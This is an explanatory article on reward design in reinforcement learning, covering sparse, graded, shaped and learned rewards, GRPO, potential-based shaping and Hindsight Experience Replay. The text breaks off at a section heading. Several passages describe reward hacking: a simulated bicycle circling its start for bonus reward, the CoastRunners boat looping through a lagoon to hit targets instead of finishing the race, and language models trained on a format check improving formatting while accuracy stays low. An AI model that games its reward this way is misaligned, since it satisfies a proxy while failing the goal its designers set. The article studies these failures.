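# Sparse, shaped and learned rewards in reinforcement learning

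## How a reward becomes something to learn from

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program tries something, the attempt is scored with a number called the reward, and a learning rule changes the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method has produced superhuman players of Go and Atari games. It is also used to train robots to walk and grasp, and AI companies use it to improve large language models after the models have learned to predict text. Designers choose the reward rather than specifying how the program should act, and a poor choice can leave the program with nothing to learn from or lead it to learn the wrong thing.

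Rewards come in several overlapping kinds. A *sparse reward* is given only for finishing the task. For example, a robot arm gets 1 when the block sits on its mark and 0 otherwise. A *graded reward* takes many values, so two failed attempts can score differently, for instance by how far the block ended up from the mark. A *shaped reward* adds terms to the task reward to guide the learner, such as a small bonus for each movement towards the block. A *learned reward* is the output of a reward model, which engineers train on judgments of quality, often people's choices between two attempts.

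The program that acts is the *agent*. At each step it is in some *state* and takes an *action*. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines the agent's *policy* as the rule it uses to select actions, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in the episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count less. The *value function* gives the average return the policy collects from a given state onwards, so a chess position from which the agent usually wins has a high value even before any reward arrives.

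*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) maps these terms onto language models. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of one), and the episode is a complete answer. The reward typically comes once, at the end, from a reward model or a *verifier*, which is a program or model that judges whether the answer is right.

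### The policy gradient

A modern policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, often billions of them. Training looks for parameters that make the expected return large:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{\tau}p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode, $p_\theta(\tau)$ is its probability under the current policy, and $R(\tau)$ is its return. Nobody can sum over all possible episodes, and differentiating the formula as it stands gives $\sum_\tau R(\tau)\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$, which is not an average over episodes and so cannot be estimated by running the policy and looking. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ gets round this, because it puts the probability back in front as a weight. The logarithm then splits the episode's probability into a sum of terms for the starting state, the agent's actions and the environment's responses. Only the actions depend on $\theta$,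 so the rest drop out:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

This is the *policy gradient*. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the algorithms that estimate it from samples, called REINFORCE. They run the policy several times, work out for each attempt which change of parameters would make that attempt more likely, multiply the change by the attempt's return, and average the results.

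The learning rule uses the reward only as a number that weights a sampled attempt, and never needs the reward's derivative. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the reward therefore need not be a smooth function of anything. It can come from a string comparison or from a person pressing one of two buttons. The drawback is that the rule has only the policy's attempts and their scores, with no information about what a better attempt would have looked like.

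Only the differences between those scores matter on average. The probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is zero, and adding the same constant to every return does not change the expected gradient. If every attempt earns 5, the updates average to zero, leaving only sampling noise. Practitioners subtract a reference level from the return to reduce this noise without changing the expected gradient. When that level is the value function, the weight on an action becomes its *advantage*, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the value of the state and $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ there.

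### Comparing attempts within a group

Estimating $V$ usually takes a second network, which for a language model may be about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did away with it. Its method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores them $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and uses the group's own average as the reference level:

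$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With a single reward at the end, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The correct answer therefore gets an advantage of about +3.87, and each wrong answer gets about −0.26.

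If all 16 rewards are equal, every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, add a small constant to the denominator to keep the division defined, and the group contributes no update. Many versions of GRPO also penalize drifting away from the starting model (the KL penalty), and in those versions the penalty alone drives the update from such a group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated this effect with 190 mathematics problems that a small model solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantage vanished on those problems, and the penalty dominated the updates.

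For a success rate $p$, the answers in a group of $G$ are all correct or all wrong with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) puts the share of such groups at 85% at the worst point of training. The share can be even higher at the start. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in groups of 8. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 0.08% of questions correctly. At that rate, 99.4% of groups would be entirely wrong, and a run of 6,400 groups would yield only about 40 mixed groups, with both correct and wrong answers to compare. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3% and the share of mixed groups to 80%, with no change to the reward or the algorithm.

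Between those extremes, the result depends largely on chance. Hou also trained the model on the bare questions, where it began with 0.23% correct, or about 0.6 correct answers per batch of 256. One run climbed to 8.9% accuracy, while another that differed only in its random seed ended at 1.3%.

A larger pool of prompts can also help, because at least one group is then more likely to have mixed rewards. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO did not learn on 30 prompts but did on 1,000. The paper's proposed explanation is equal-reward groups, though these were not counted.

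### One success in a thousand

If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, and training samples 16 attempts at a time, the chance that a group contains any success is $1-0.999^{16}\approx1.6\%$. About 62 groups in 63 contain only failures, and a pass-or-fail reward provides no learning signal from them.

If a judge ranks the same 16 failures and the ranks serve as scores from 1 to 16, the scores have a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 4.6. The best failure gets an advantage of +1.63 and the worst gets −1.63, so there is an update every time.

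The ranking helps only if making the higher-ranked failures more likely also makes success more likely. A judge that ranked the answers at random would produce updates just as often and just as large, since GRPO rescales whatever spread of rewards it receives. Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3, an open language model, on 100 mathematics prompts with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps. A Qwen model that already strongly tended to produce correct mathematics improved under similar training. They attribute these results to random rewards on a narrow set of prompts reinforcing whatever the model already tends to produce.

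A judge with some real information does better than that. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) describes a model learning to sort words into categories. When only exact matches were rewarded, the average reward stayed near zero for 100,000 episodes. When the reward was based on similarity to a parent model's answer, the average rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. Each curve plots the reward used in that run, so the results show that the model could learn to raise its similarity score, but not how many words it sorted correctly.

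The arithmetic of rare success shows up even in the smallest possible policy, a single choice between success and failure with one parameter $\theta$, a logit, that sets the probability of success:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

A success pays 1 and a failure 0, so the expected reward is $p$ itself. In the policy gradient, a success occurs with probability $p$ and contributes $1\times\frac{d\log p}{d\theta}=1-p$. A failure contributes nothing, because its weight is zero. The expected slope is therefore

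$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p(1-p)$$

The slope is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and just under 0.001 at $p=0.001$, about 250 times smaller. With a fixed step size, learning slows by more than this factor, because each step changes $\theta$ in proportion to the slope, and the resulting change in $p$ is proportional to the slope again. So $p$ grows at a rate of $p^2(1-p)^2$. Going from 0.001 to 0.002 takes about 500 units of training time, while going from 0.1 to 0.2 takes about 7.

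This describes only the average behaviour. A single run gets no signal for hundreds of attempts and then one update of almost full size, and the standard deviation of a one-attempt gradient estimate is about 32 times its mean. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) finds the same pattern in language models and adds that the gradient is exactly zero for a policy that always gives the same wrong answer. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces the problem but does not remove it. In very large groups, it changes the slope to roughly $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which cuts the 250-fold gap to 16-fold, but a group of 16 failures has no reward differences to rescale. $p(1-p)$ is also the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, and a theorem about language models trained on learned preference scores links the speed of learning to reward variance more generally.

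### Information in a pass-or-fail result

Another way to measure the shortage is in bits. A result that comes up "pass" with probability $p$ carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p=0.5$, where the outcome is hardest to predict. At $p=0.001$ it is about 0.011 bits, and all 16 attempts together give about 0.18. *STRIDE* (2026) states the general limit: what a reward can reveal about the correct reasoning cannot exceed the entropy of the reward. Answers that went wrong in entirely different ways all receive the same zero.

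Predicting text supplies far more information per token than a pass-or-fail reward. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from Oxford AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, estimates that predicting text supplies at most 16 bits per token early in training and perhaps 3 later on. A reasoning episode of 10,000 tokens that ends in pass or fail yields at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, predicting text supplies on the order of a million times more information per unit of computation.

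If reinforcement learning takes in as little information as such estimates suggest, a small number of parameters should be enough to hold it. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this in September 2025. Its *LoRA Without Regret* compared ordinary training, which changes every weight, with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each weight matrix. The training used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which provide at most 320,000 bits at a maximum of one bit per attempt. By the same count, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero took in at most 5.3 million bits over its whole training by reinforcement. The smallest LoRA for a model of 8 billion parameters has 3 million parameters, and it learned as well as ordinary training did. The experiment did not measure how much information the models took in, but the result is consistent with a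 small amount.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why language models often improve visibly within ten steps of reinforcement learning, when ten steps of text prediction achieve next to nothing. It argues that the few bits of information in the reward all concern the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to it. The essay also acknowledges that this works only if the model already succeeds at a reasonable rate. Its explanation is therefore of little help for a learner that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

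A score with more possible values can carry more information. A full ranking of 16 answers can carry up to 44 bits ($\log_2 16!$), and a reward stored as a 32-bit number can carry up to 32. Oxford AIGI doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a number. The doubt is reasonable, because the maximum includes bits that are unrelated to the quality of the attempt. A random 32-bit number, for example, carries 32 bits but no information about quality. The learner can use only the part of the score that varies with how good the attempt was.

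### Two meanings of "dense"

Researchers use "dense", the usual opposite of "sparse", in two senses. It can mean that a reward arrives more often, at intermediate steps as well as at the end, or that it distinguishes more finely between whole attempts. A reward can have either property without the other.

| | Two values | Many values |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | Final answer right or wrong | Similarity of the whole answer to a target |
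| At each step | Each step right or wrong | Estimated chance of success after each step |

Plain GRPO gives every token of an answer the same credit, so a solution that sets the problem up correctly but makes a mistake in its last line loses credit for its correct lines too. *DeepSeekMath* already included a step-level variant, in which a model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it. Such scores can take a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues estimated each step's worth by sampling continuations from it, and these continuations made up 91% of all text generated in training.

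Clay and colleagues call a reward dense when it grades the finished answer. They trained models to produce one film quotation and scored each output by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn it into the target. This score raised one model's chance of producing the line from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, compared with 10% for a reward given only for exact matches. They also trained a model with 7 billion parameters on one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, which it initially solved about 4% of the time. A pass-or-fail reward raised this to 10.2%, while partial credit for any of five intermediate results, awarded by a second language model, raised it to 92.2%. Because this was a single problem with a known solution and a marking scheme written for it, the result is weak evidence of how often people could build such a reward.

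Fine grading and step rewards solve different problems. Fine grading gives different scores to attempts that have all failed, providing the differences that a learner with a one-in-a-thousand success rate lacks. Step rewards help identify which parts of an attempt deserve credit or blame, but they make a group of failed attempts useful for learning only if the attempts' step scores differ.

### Adding to the goal and replacing it

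Shaping and learned rewards can both give a beginner differences in reward to learn from, but shaping keeps the task reward, while a learned reward usually replaces it. A shaped reward has the form $r+F$, where $r$ is the task reward and $F$ is the guidance, so the learner is still rewarded for success. If $F$ has the form known as potential-based shaping, adding it also leaves the best policies unchanged. When a learned reward $\hat r$ replaces $r$, the best policy is whichever one the reward model scores highest, and where the model is wrong, no reward for real success remains to correct the learner.

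A *proxy reward* is the reward that training optimises, as distinct from what its designers want. Most rewards are proxies to some degree, including sparse ones. For example, a program may check only a final number when the goal is sound mathematics. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that damage it.

Random errors in a proxy reward do less harm than errors that always favour the same feature, because random errors average out over many attempts, while consistent ones teach the policy to produce that feature. Hou trained the same model, starting from 18.3% accuracy on GSM8K, with three different rewards. An exact check of the answer raised accuracy to 44.4%. A check that gave the wrong result at random 10% of the time did about as well, with 42.1% and 45.9% in two runs. If the check errs with probability $\epsilon$, and $\eta$ is 1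 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is $(1-2\epsilon)\eta+\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.1$, right answers receive 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, and GRPO's normalization cancels both the shift and the shrinkage, leaving only some extra noise. The third reward checked only whether the answer had the required format. Under that reward, 97% of answers were correctly formatted, close to the maximum score, but accuracy reached only 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in the other.

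Finer grading has its own weakness, because it also rewards answers that are only close. In Clay and colleagues' film-quotation task, a model that already knew the line gave the exact wording less often when trained on edit distance than when trained on exact matches, probably because a near miss earned almost as much reward. On the competition problem, they also trained a version of the model after first suppressing the correct answer. With partial credit, its average reward rose steadily to about 0.6, but it solved the problem in none of 128 attempts.

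## A simulated bicycle and rewards shaped by hand

A bicycle steered at random soon falls over, so a program learning to ride one would almost never receive a reward for reaching a distant goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) worked on this problem with a program that had to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres from the start. According to Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues (2024), in *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model*, one neural network kept the bicycle upright and another steered it.

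The idea of shaping came from behavioural psychology. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their account, quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016).

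The bicycle earns the bonus on the half of each circle that leads towards the goal and receives no penalty on the other half. If the bonus were proportional to the distance gained, each lap of a circle with a radius of 20 metres would earn the bonus for 40 metres of progress. Twenty-five laps would earn as much bonus as the whole ride to the goal, and the bicycle could earn more by continuing to circle.

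*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) lists the bicycle among many cases of designers rewarding a means as if it were the end, though it wrongly places the circles around the goal. It quotes Sutton and Barto's textbook, which warns that an agent rewarded for subgoals may find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal. Parr describes the same problem in robot soccer, where a robot that earns a bonus for getting the ball can collect the bonus by vibrating against the ball without ever trying to score.

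### A loop with a profit

Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to one small enough to work by hand. It has four places in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each step between neighbouring places gives a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal gives 100. The direct route from the leftmost place takes three steps between places and then the step into the goal, for a total reward of 97.

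Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step to the right. The direct route now earns 106. But the agent can also take two steps right and two steps left, which brings it back to where it began:

$$(-1+3)+(-1+3)-1-1=+2$$

After 54 such laps it has collected 108, more than the direct route gives. With no discounting and no time limit, the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal. Raising the goal reward would only increase the number of laps needed to exceed it.

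### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot create such a loop. The designer first assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state, usually a higher number for states that look closer to success. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$, the bonus is the discounted change in potential:

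$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the task's discount factor. In the four-place problem $\gamma=1$. Potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0 for the four places, and 0 for the goal, give the same bonus of 3 for a step to the right. A step to the left now gets a bonus of −3, so the bonuses around the loop add up to $+3+3-3-3=0$. The lap again loses 4, as it did without bonuses.

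The cancellation extends to whole episodes. Over an episode of $N$ steps, each intermediate potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of its starting state, but it can influence which state it ends in. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) shows that the final state's potential can therefore change what the agent prefers to do. In his example, one final state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the unrewarded state yields $1000\gamma$ and entering the rewarded one yields $100+10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the unrewarded state whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting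 the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, fixes this. Every episode from the same start then gets the same total bonus, $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does.

### Why the best policies stay the same

Ng and colleagues' result also covers tasks that never end, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

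$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the average. The potential of $s'$ is the same for every next action $a'$, so it can move inside the maximum:

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

Now write $\tilde Q(s,a)$ for $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. The middle terms are the shaping bonus $F$, which leaves

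$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+F(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}\tilde Q(s',a')\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. When $\gamma<1$ and the rewards and potentials are bounded, it has only one bounded solution, so $\tilde Q$ gives the optimal action values of the shaped task. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, from the value of every action in state $s$, which leaves the best action unchanged.

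The same algebra works for any fixed policy, as Klassen notes, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original one. The proof doesn't require a sensible potential, so a designer could assign its values at random without changing which policies are best.

### Bonuses of any other form

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. A change to the reward that does not have the potential-based form can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, unless the change only multiplies the whole reward by a positive constant. The undiscounted case shows why. If the bonuses around a loop add up to more than zero, then in some environment the step penalties are small enough for the agent to gain reward by circling. If they add up to less than zero, they discourage the agent from going round the loop even in an environment where it should, such as one with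 a patrol route.

The converse does not mean that every other bonus is harmful in every task. In the four-place problem, a bonus of $b$ for each step to the right makes the lap worth $2b-4$, so the direct route remains best for any $b$ below 2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. But to use this wider set, a designer must know how the environment works, and someone who knew the bicycle's dynamics that well would have less need for reinforcement learning.

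Language models now write reward functions too, and these need not have the potential-based form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that its generated rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. When a bonus is repeated at every step, the agent can collect more reward by delaying the end of an episode. A bonus given once for reaching a milestone does not accumulate this way, but it can still change which route the agent prefers.

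### The ideal potential

The theorem leaves the choice of potential open, and the best choice is the optimal value function $V^*(s)$, the average return from state $s$ under the best policy. The shaped reward for an action then averages

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V^*(s')-V^*(s)\big]=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

This is the action's advantage over the best available action. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The agent no longer has to work out the long-term consequences of its choice, because the immediate reward already accounts for them. Parr adds that value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the values of all states, would finish after one pass if those values started at zero.

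Anyone who knew $V^*$ would already have solved the task, so in practice designers look for a rough estimate. Learned functions can sometimes serve the same purpose. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) obtains potentials from a model that processes both images and text. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 2025 work by Adamczyk and colleagues, who used the agent's current value estimate as the potential and reported faster training across a suite of Atari games. This creates a feedback loop, because the bonus computed from the estimate then changes the estimate.

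Ng and colleagues tested rough estimates of the ideal potential in grid worlds. The agent started in one corner of a square grid and had to reach the opposite corner, receiving a reward of −1 per step. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, counted in squares along the grid, divided by 0.8. An attempted move towards the goal gains roughly 0.8 squares on average, so it raises this potential by about 1, which offsets the −1 for the step. The shaped reward for a good move is therefore close to zero, as it would be with the ideal potential, while a move away from the goal averages about −2. The agent learned faster with either this potential or half of it than it did without shaping.

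In a second grid world the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. For this task the potential was

$$\Phi(s)=-\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals already reached and $t$ is an estimate of the total steps needed. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of $t$. This is a bonus for a subgoal, which the textbook warning advises against, but in a form that cannot change the best policy. It helped here too.

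### Shaping as a first guess

Many reinforcement learning programs store an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state and correct it after every step. The common rule known as Q-learning changes the estimate in proportion to the error

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two such learners. The first receives potential-based bonuses, while the second receives none but starts with estimates that are higher by $\Phi(s)$ in each state. In the second learner's first error, the higher estimates add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ through the next state and $-\Phi(s)$ through the current one, which sum to the first learner's bonus. Both learners therefore make the same correction, so their estimates still differ by $\Phi(s)$, and the same argument applies at every later step. If they choose actions by comparing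 estimates within a state, as nearly all such programs do, they also behave identically.

Potential-based shaping thus supplies an initial estimate of each state's value, which experience then overwrites. This equivalence between shaping and choosing initial values holds when the potential is fixed and the estimates are stored in a table. If the potential changes during training, the optimal policies stay the same, but no choice of initial values reproduces the learning process.

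Poor initial estimates can make learning very slow. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal to reach, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too low. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because the actions the learner tries turn out worse than estimated and it switches to others.

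Even the ideal potential can fail in this way. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a learner $V^*$ as its potential on a 25-by-25 grid. When every estimate started at 1 or at −1, the learner had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. With a start at 1, every action turns out worse than its estimate, including the right one, so the learner has to try them all. A start at −1 makes the first action it tries look better than the rest, even if that action is wrong. Starting at zero led to fast learning, although performance took much longer to become steady, and their analysis puts the ideal start just below zero. They also show that adding a suitable constant to the potential of all non-final states can have the same effect as changing the initial estimates, which is useful when the estimates come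 from a neural network.

### How much time shaping saves

Shaping that preserves the best policy does not necessarily speed up learning, and for years researchers had little theory about its effect on speed. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) supplied some in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*. They measure regret, the total return lost during training by not following the best policy from the start. A learner that does not know where the reward is may have to visit every state at least once. Gupta and colleagues give the learner a rough value estimate $\tilde V$ and a factor $\beta$ such that the true value never exceeds $\beta\tilde V$.

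Their algorithm makes an optimistic estimate of each action's value and takes the action with the highest estimate. It uses $\tilde V$ to cap those estimates and to set the size of a bonus for exploring unfamiliar actions. If an action's capped estimate is lower than what the agent can get by acting well, the algorithm soon stops choosing that action, and so stops visiting states that can only be reached through such actions. The main term of the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of remaining states. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is at one end, a good $\tilde V$ can rule out half the states, which lowers that term by about 29%.

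In simulated mazes the shaped algorithm did better than the same algorithm without $\tilde V$, and capping the estimates usually helped more than adjusting the exploration bonus. The gain was large in a double corridor with many irrelevant states on one side, but much smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Very inaccurate estimates slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal. These results show that a good guess about value helps, but they do not directly measure the effect of potential-based bonuses, because the algorithm never adds $F$ to the reward.

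*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives an example with a larger difference. According to its formulas, an agent learning from the task reward alone needs over a million samples on average in a chain with 20 states on each side of the start. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states reduces this to 840, and combining the bonus with a shaped reward reduces it to at most 42. The shaping in this example comes from the agent's own successes, so it doesn't help until the agent has succeeded once, and the agent needs the exploration bonus to reach that first success. A potential written by hand can guide the agent from the first step.

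### A running humanoid

Most tests of potential-based shaping used small problems such as grids. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tried it on a simulation of a humanoid robot from MIT, with a policy that controlled ten leg joints. The basic reward was mainly for running and turning at the commanded speeds. They also used three common shaping terms, for keeping the body upright, keeping it at a height of 0.6 metres, and holding the legs symmetrically. One version added these terms directly to the reward at every step, while another used them as potentials and rewarded only improvement.

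With tuned weights, all three versions, including the one without shaping, reached similar performance. Potential-based shaping gave slightly higher returns slightly sooner. More importantly, its variance across ten training runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 without shaping. It was also far less sensitive than direct shaping when the researchers varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Large direct bonuses led the robot to hold the rewarded posture and run less well, since a running body naturally leans and sways.

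Jeon and colleagues departed from the theorem in one respect. They found that the discount in $F$ made training unstable, so they set $\gamma=1$ in the bonus while keeping $\gamma=0.99$ in the learning algorithm. Müller and Kudenko's analysis helps explain the instability. With $\gamma=0.99$ in the bonus, an agent in a state of potential 100 receives a negative bonus for any improvement smaller than about 1.01. Removing the discount fixes this but gives up the theorem's strict guarantee. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a bonus for improvement makes rewards easier to tune, but weaker evidence about the theorem itself.

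### The boat that never finished

The theorem guarantees that the best policy for the designer's original reward stays the best, whether or not that reward describes the real goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race.

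The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than was possible by finishing the course in the normal way.

The boat circled for reward as the bicycle did, but adding potential-based shaping to the game's score would not have fixed this. Circling scored higher than finishing without shaping, so it would still have scored higher with it. The researchers would have needed a different base reward, such as one for finishing the race. They could then have used progress along the course as a potential, so that moving backward lost as much reward as moving forward gained. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) asks whether the boat would have circled at all if the targets had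 been laid out slightly differently or the track had had no lagoon. It may well not have, in which case the same faulty reward could have seemed like a good one.

### The best policy and the policy learned

A correct base reward and a valid potential do not ensure that a learner reaches the best policy in the time available. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this in a simulated trading game whose best policy can be calculated exactly. The learner was trained with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, and the calculated optimal values served as the potential. There were five pairs of training runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in whether they used shaping. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and the payoff improved in only three of the five pairs. Five pairs are too few to tell whether shaping helped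 a little or not at all, but even with an ideal potential, the shaped learners did not reliably find the best policy.

Shaping can also make the outcome worse. In a grid-world test in *RECREG* (2026), one learning algorithm became slightly unstable with potential-based shaping and settled on a suboptimal policy. A second algorithm collapsed to the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward. Neither result contradicts the theorem, because shaping did not change which policy was best. The proof compares the values of finished policies and leaves out exploration, step sizes and the limits of neural networks, all of which affect the policy that training produces.

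Better learning algorithms can also reduce the need for guidance. Weyrer and colleagues report that, about twenty years after the first bicycle experiments, Le and Chung used newer methods to train a single agent to balance the bicycle and steer it to the target without shaping.

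## A robot arm rewarded only for success

Suppose a robot arm has to push a box to a mark on a table. One line of code can check for success by testing whether the box is within a few centimetres of the mark. Writing a reward that guides the arm towards success is harder. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work that trained an arm to stack two bricks using a reward with five complicated terms that each needed careful weighting. Designing such a reward takes expertise in both reinforcement learning and the task, and it is impossible if the designers don't know what good behaviour would look like.

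A reward for success alone also leaves the method open, so the arm may push the box or roll it. The arm gets no reward for partial progress, so it cannot collect reward without finishing the task, whereas the bicycle could by circling. But an untrained arm almost never gets the reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI kept the sparse reward and changed how the learner uses its failures.

### Storing a failure as a success

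They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary learning algorithm concludes only that the shot failed. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it shows how to hit that spot. Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) applies this reasoning to every attempt:

1. The policy and the estimated action values take the goal $g$ as an extra input, alongside the state.
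2. The arm attempts a goal, and the algorithm stores every step in a memory. The reward for a step is 0 if the box is then within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of $g$, and −1 otherwise.
3. The algorithm stores the same steps again with a different goal $g'$, such as the place where the box ended up, and recalculates the rewards. The attempt now ends in success.
4. The networks train on random samples from the memory, which contains both versions.

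The goal influenced the arm's actions but not how the box responded to them, so the record of the attempt is equally valid for the new goal. Learning from that record requires an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions that the current policy would not have chosen. Q-learning is off-policy, while the basic policy gradient needs attempts made by the current policy.

A single relabelled failure teaches the arm only how to reach a place other than the intended goal. But the networks take the goal as an input, so what they learn about many such places carries over to others nearby. The substitute goals also get harder during training, because a more skilful arm moves the box to places that an arm moving at random would not.

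Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem, in which the agent flips one bit at a time to turn one string of $n$ bits into another. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so random flipping will practically never find the right one. A neural-network version of Q-learning solved the problem for up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it. The researchers acknowledge that a reward based on distance to the target string would also have worked here, so the robot arm was the more important test.

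### Pushing, sliding and lifting

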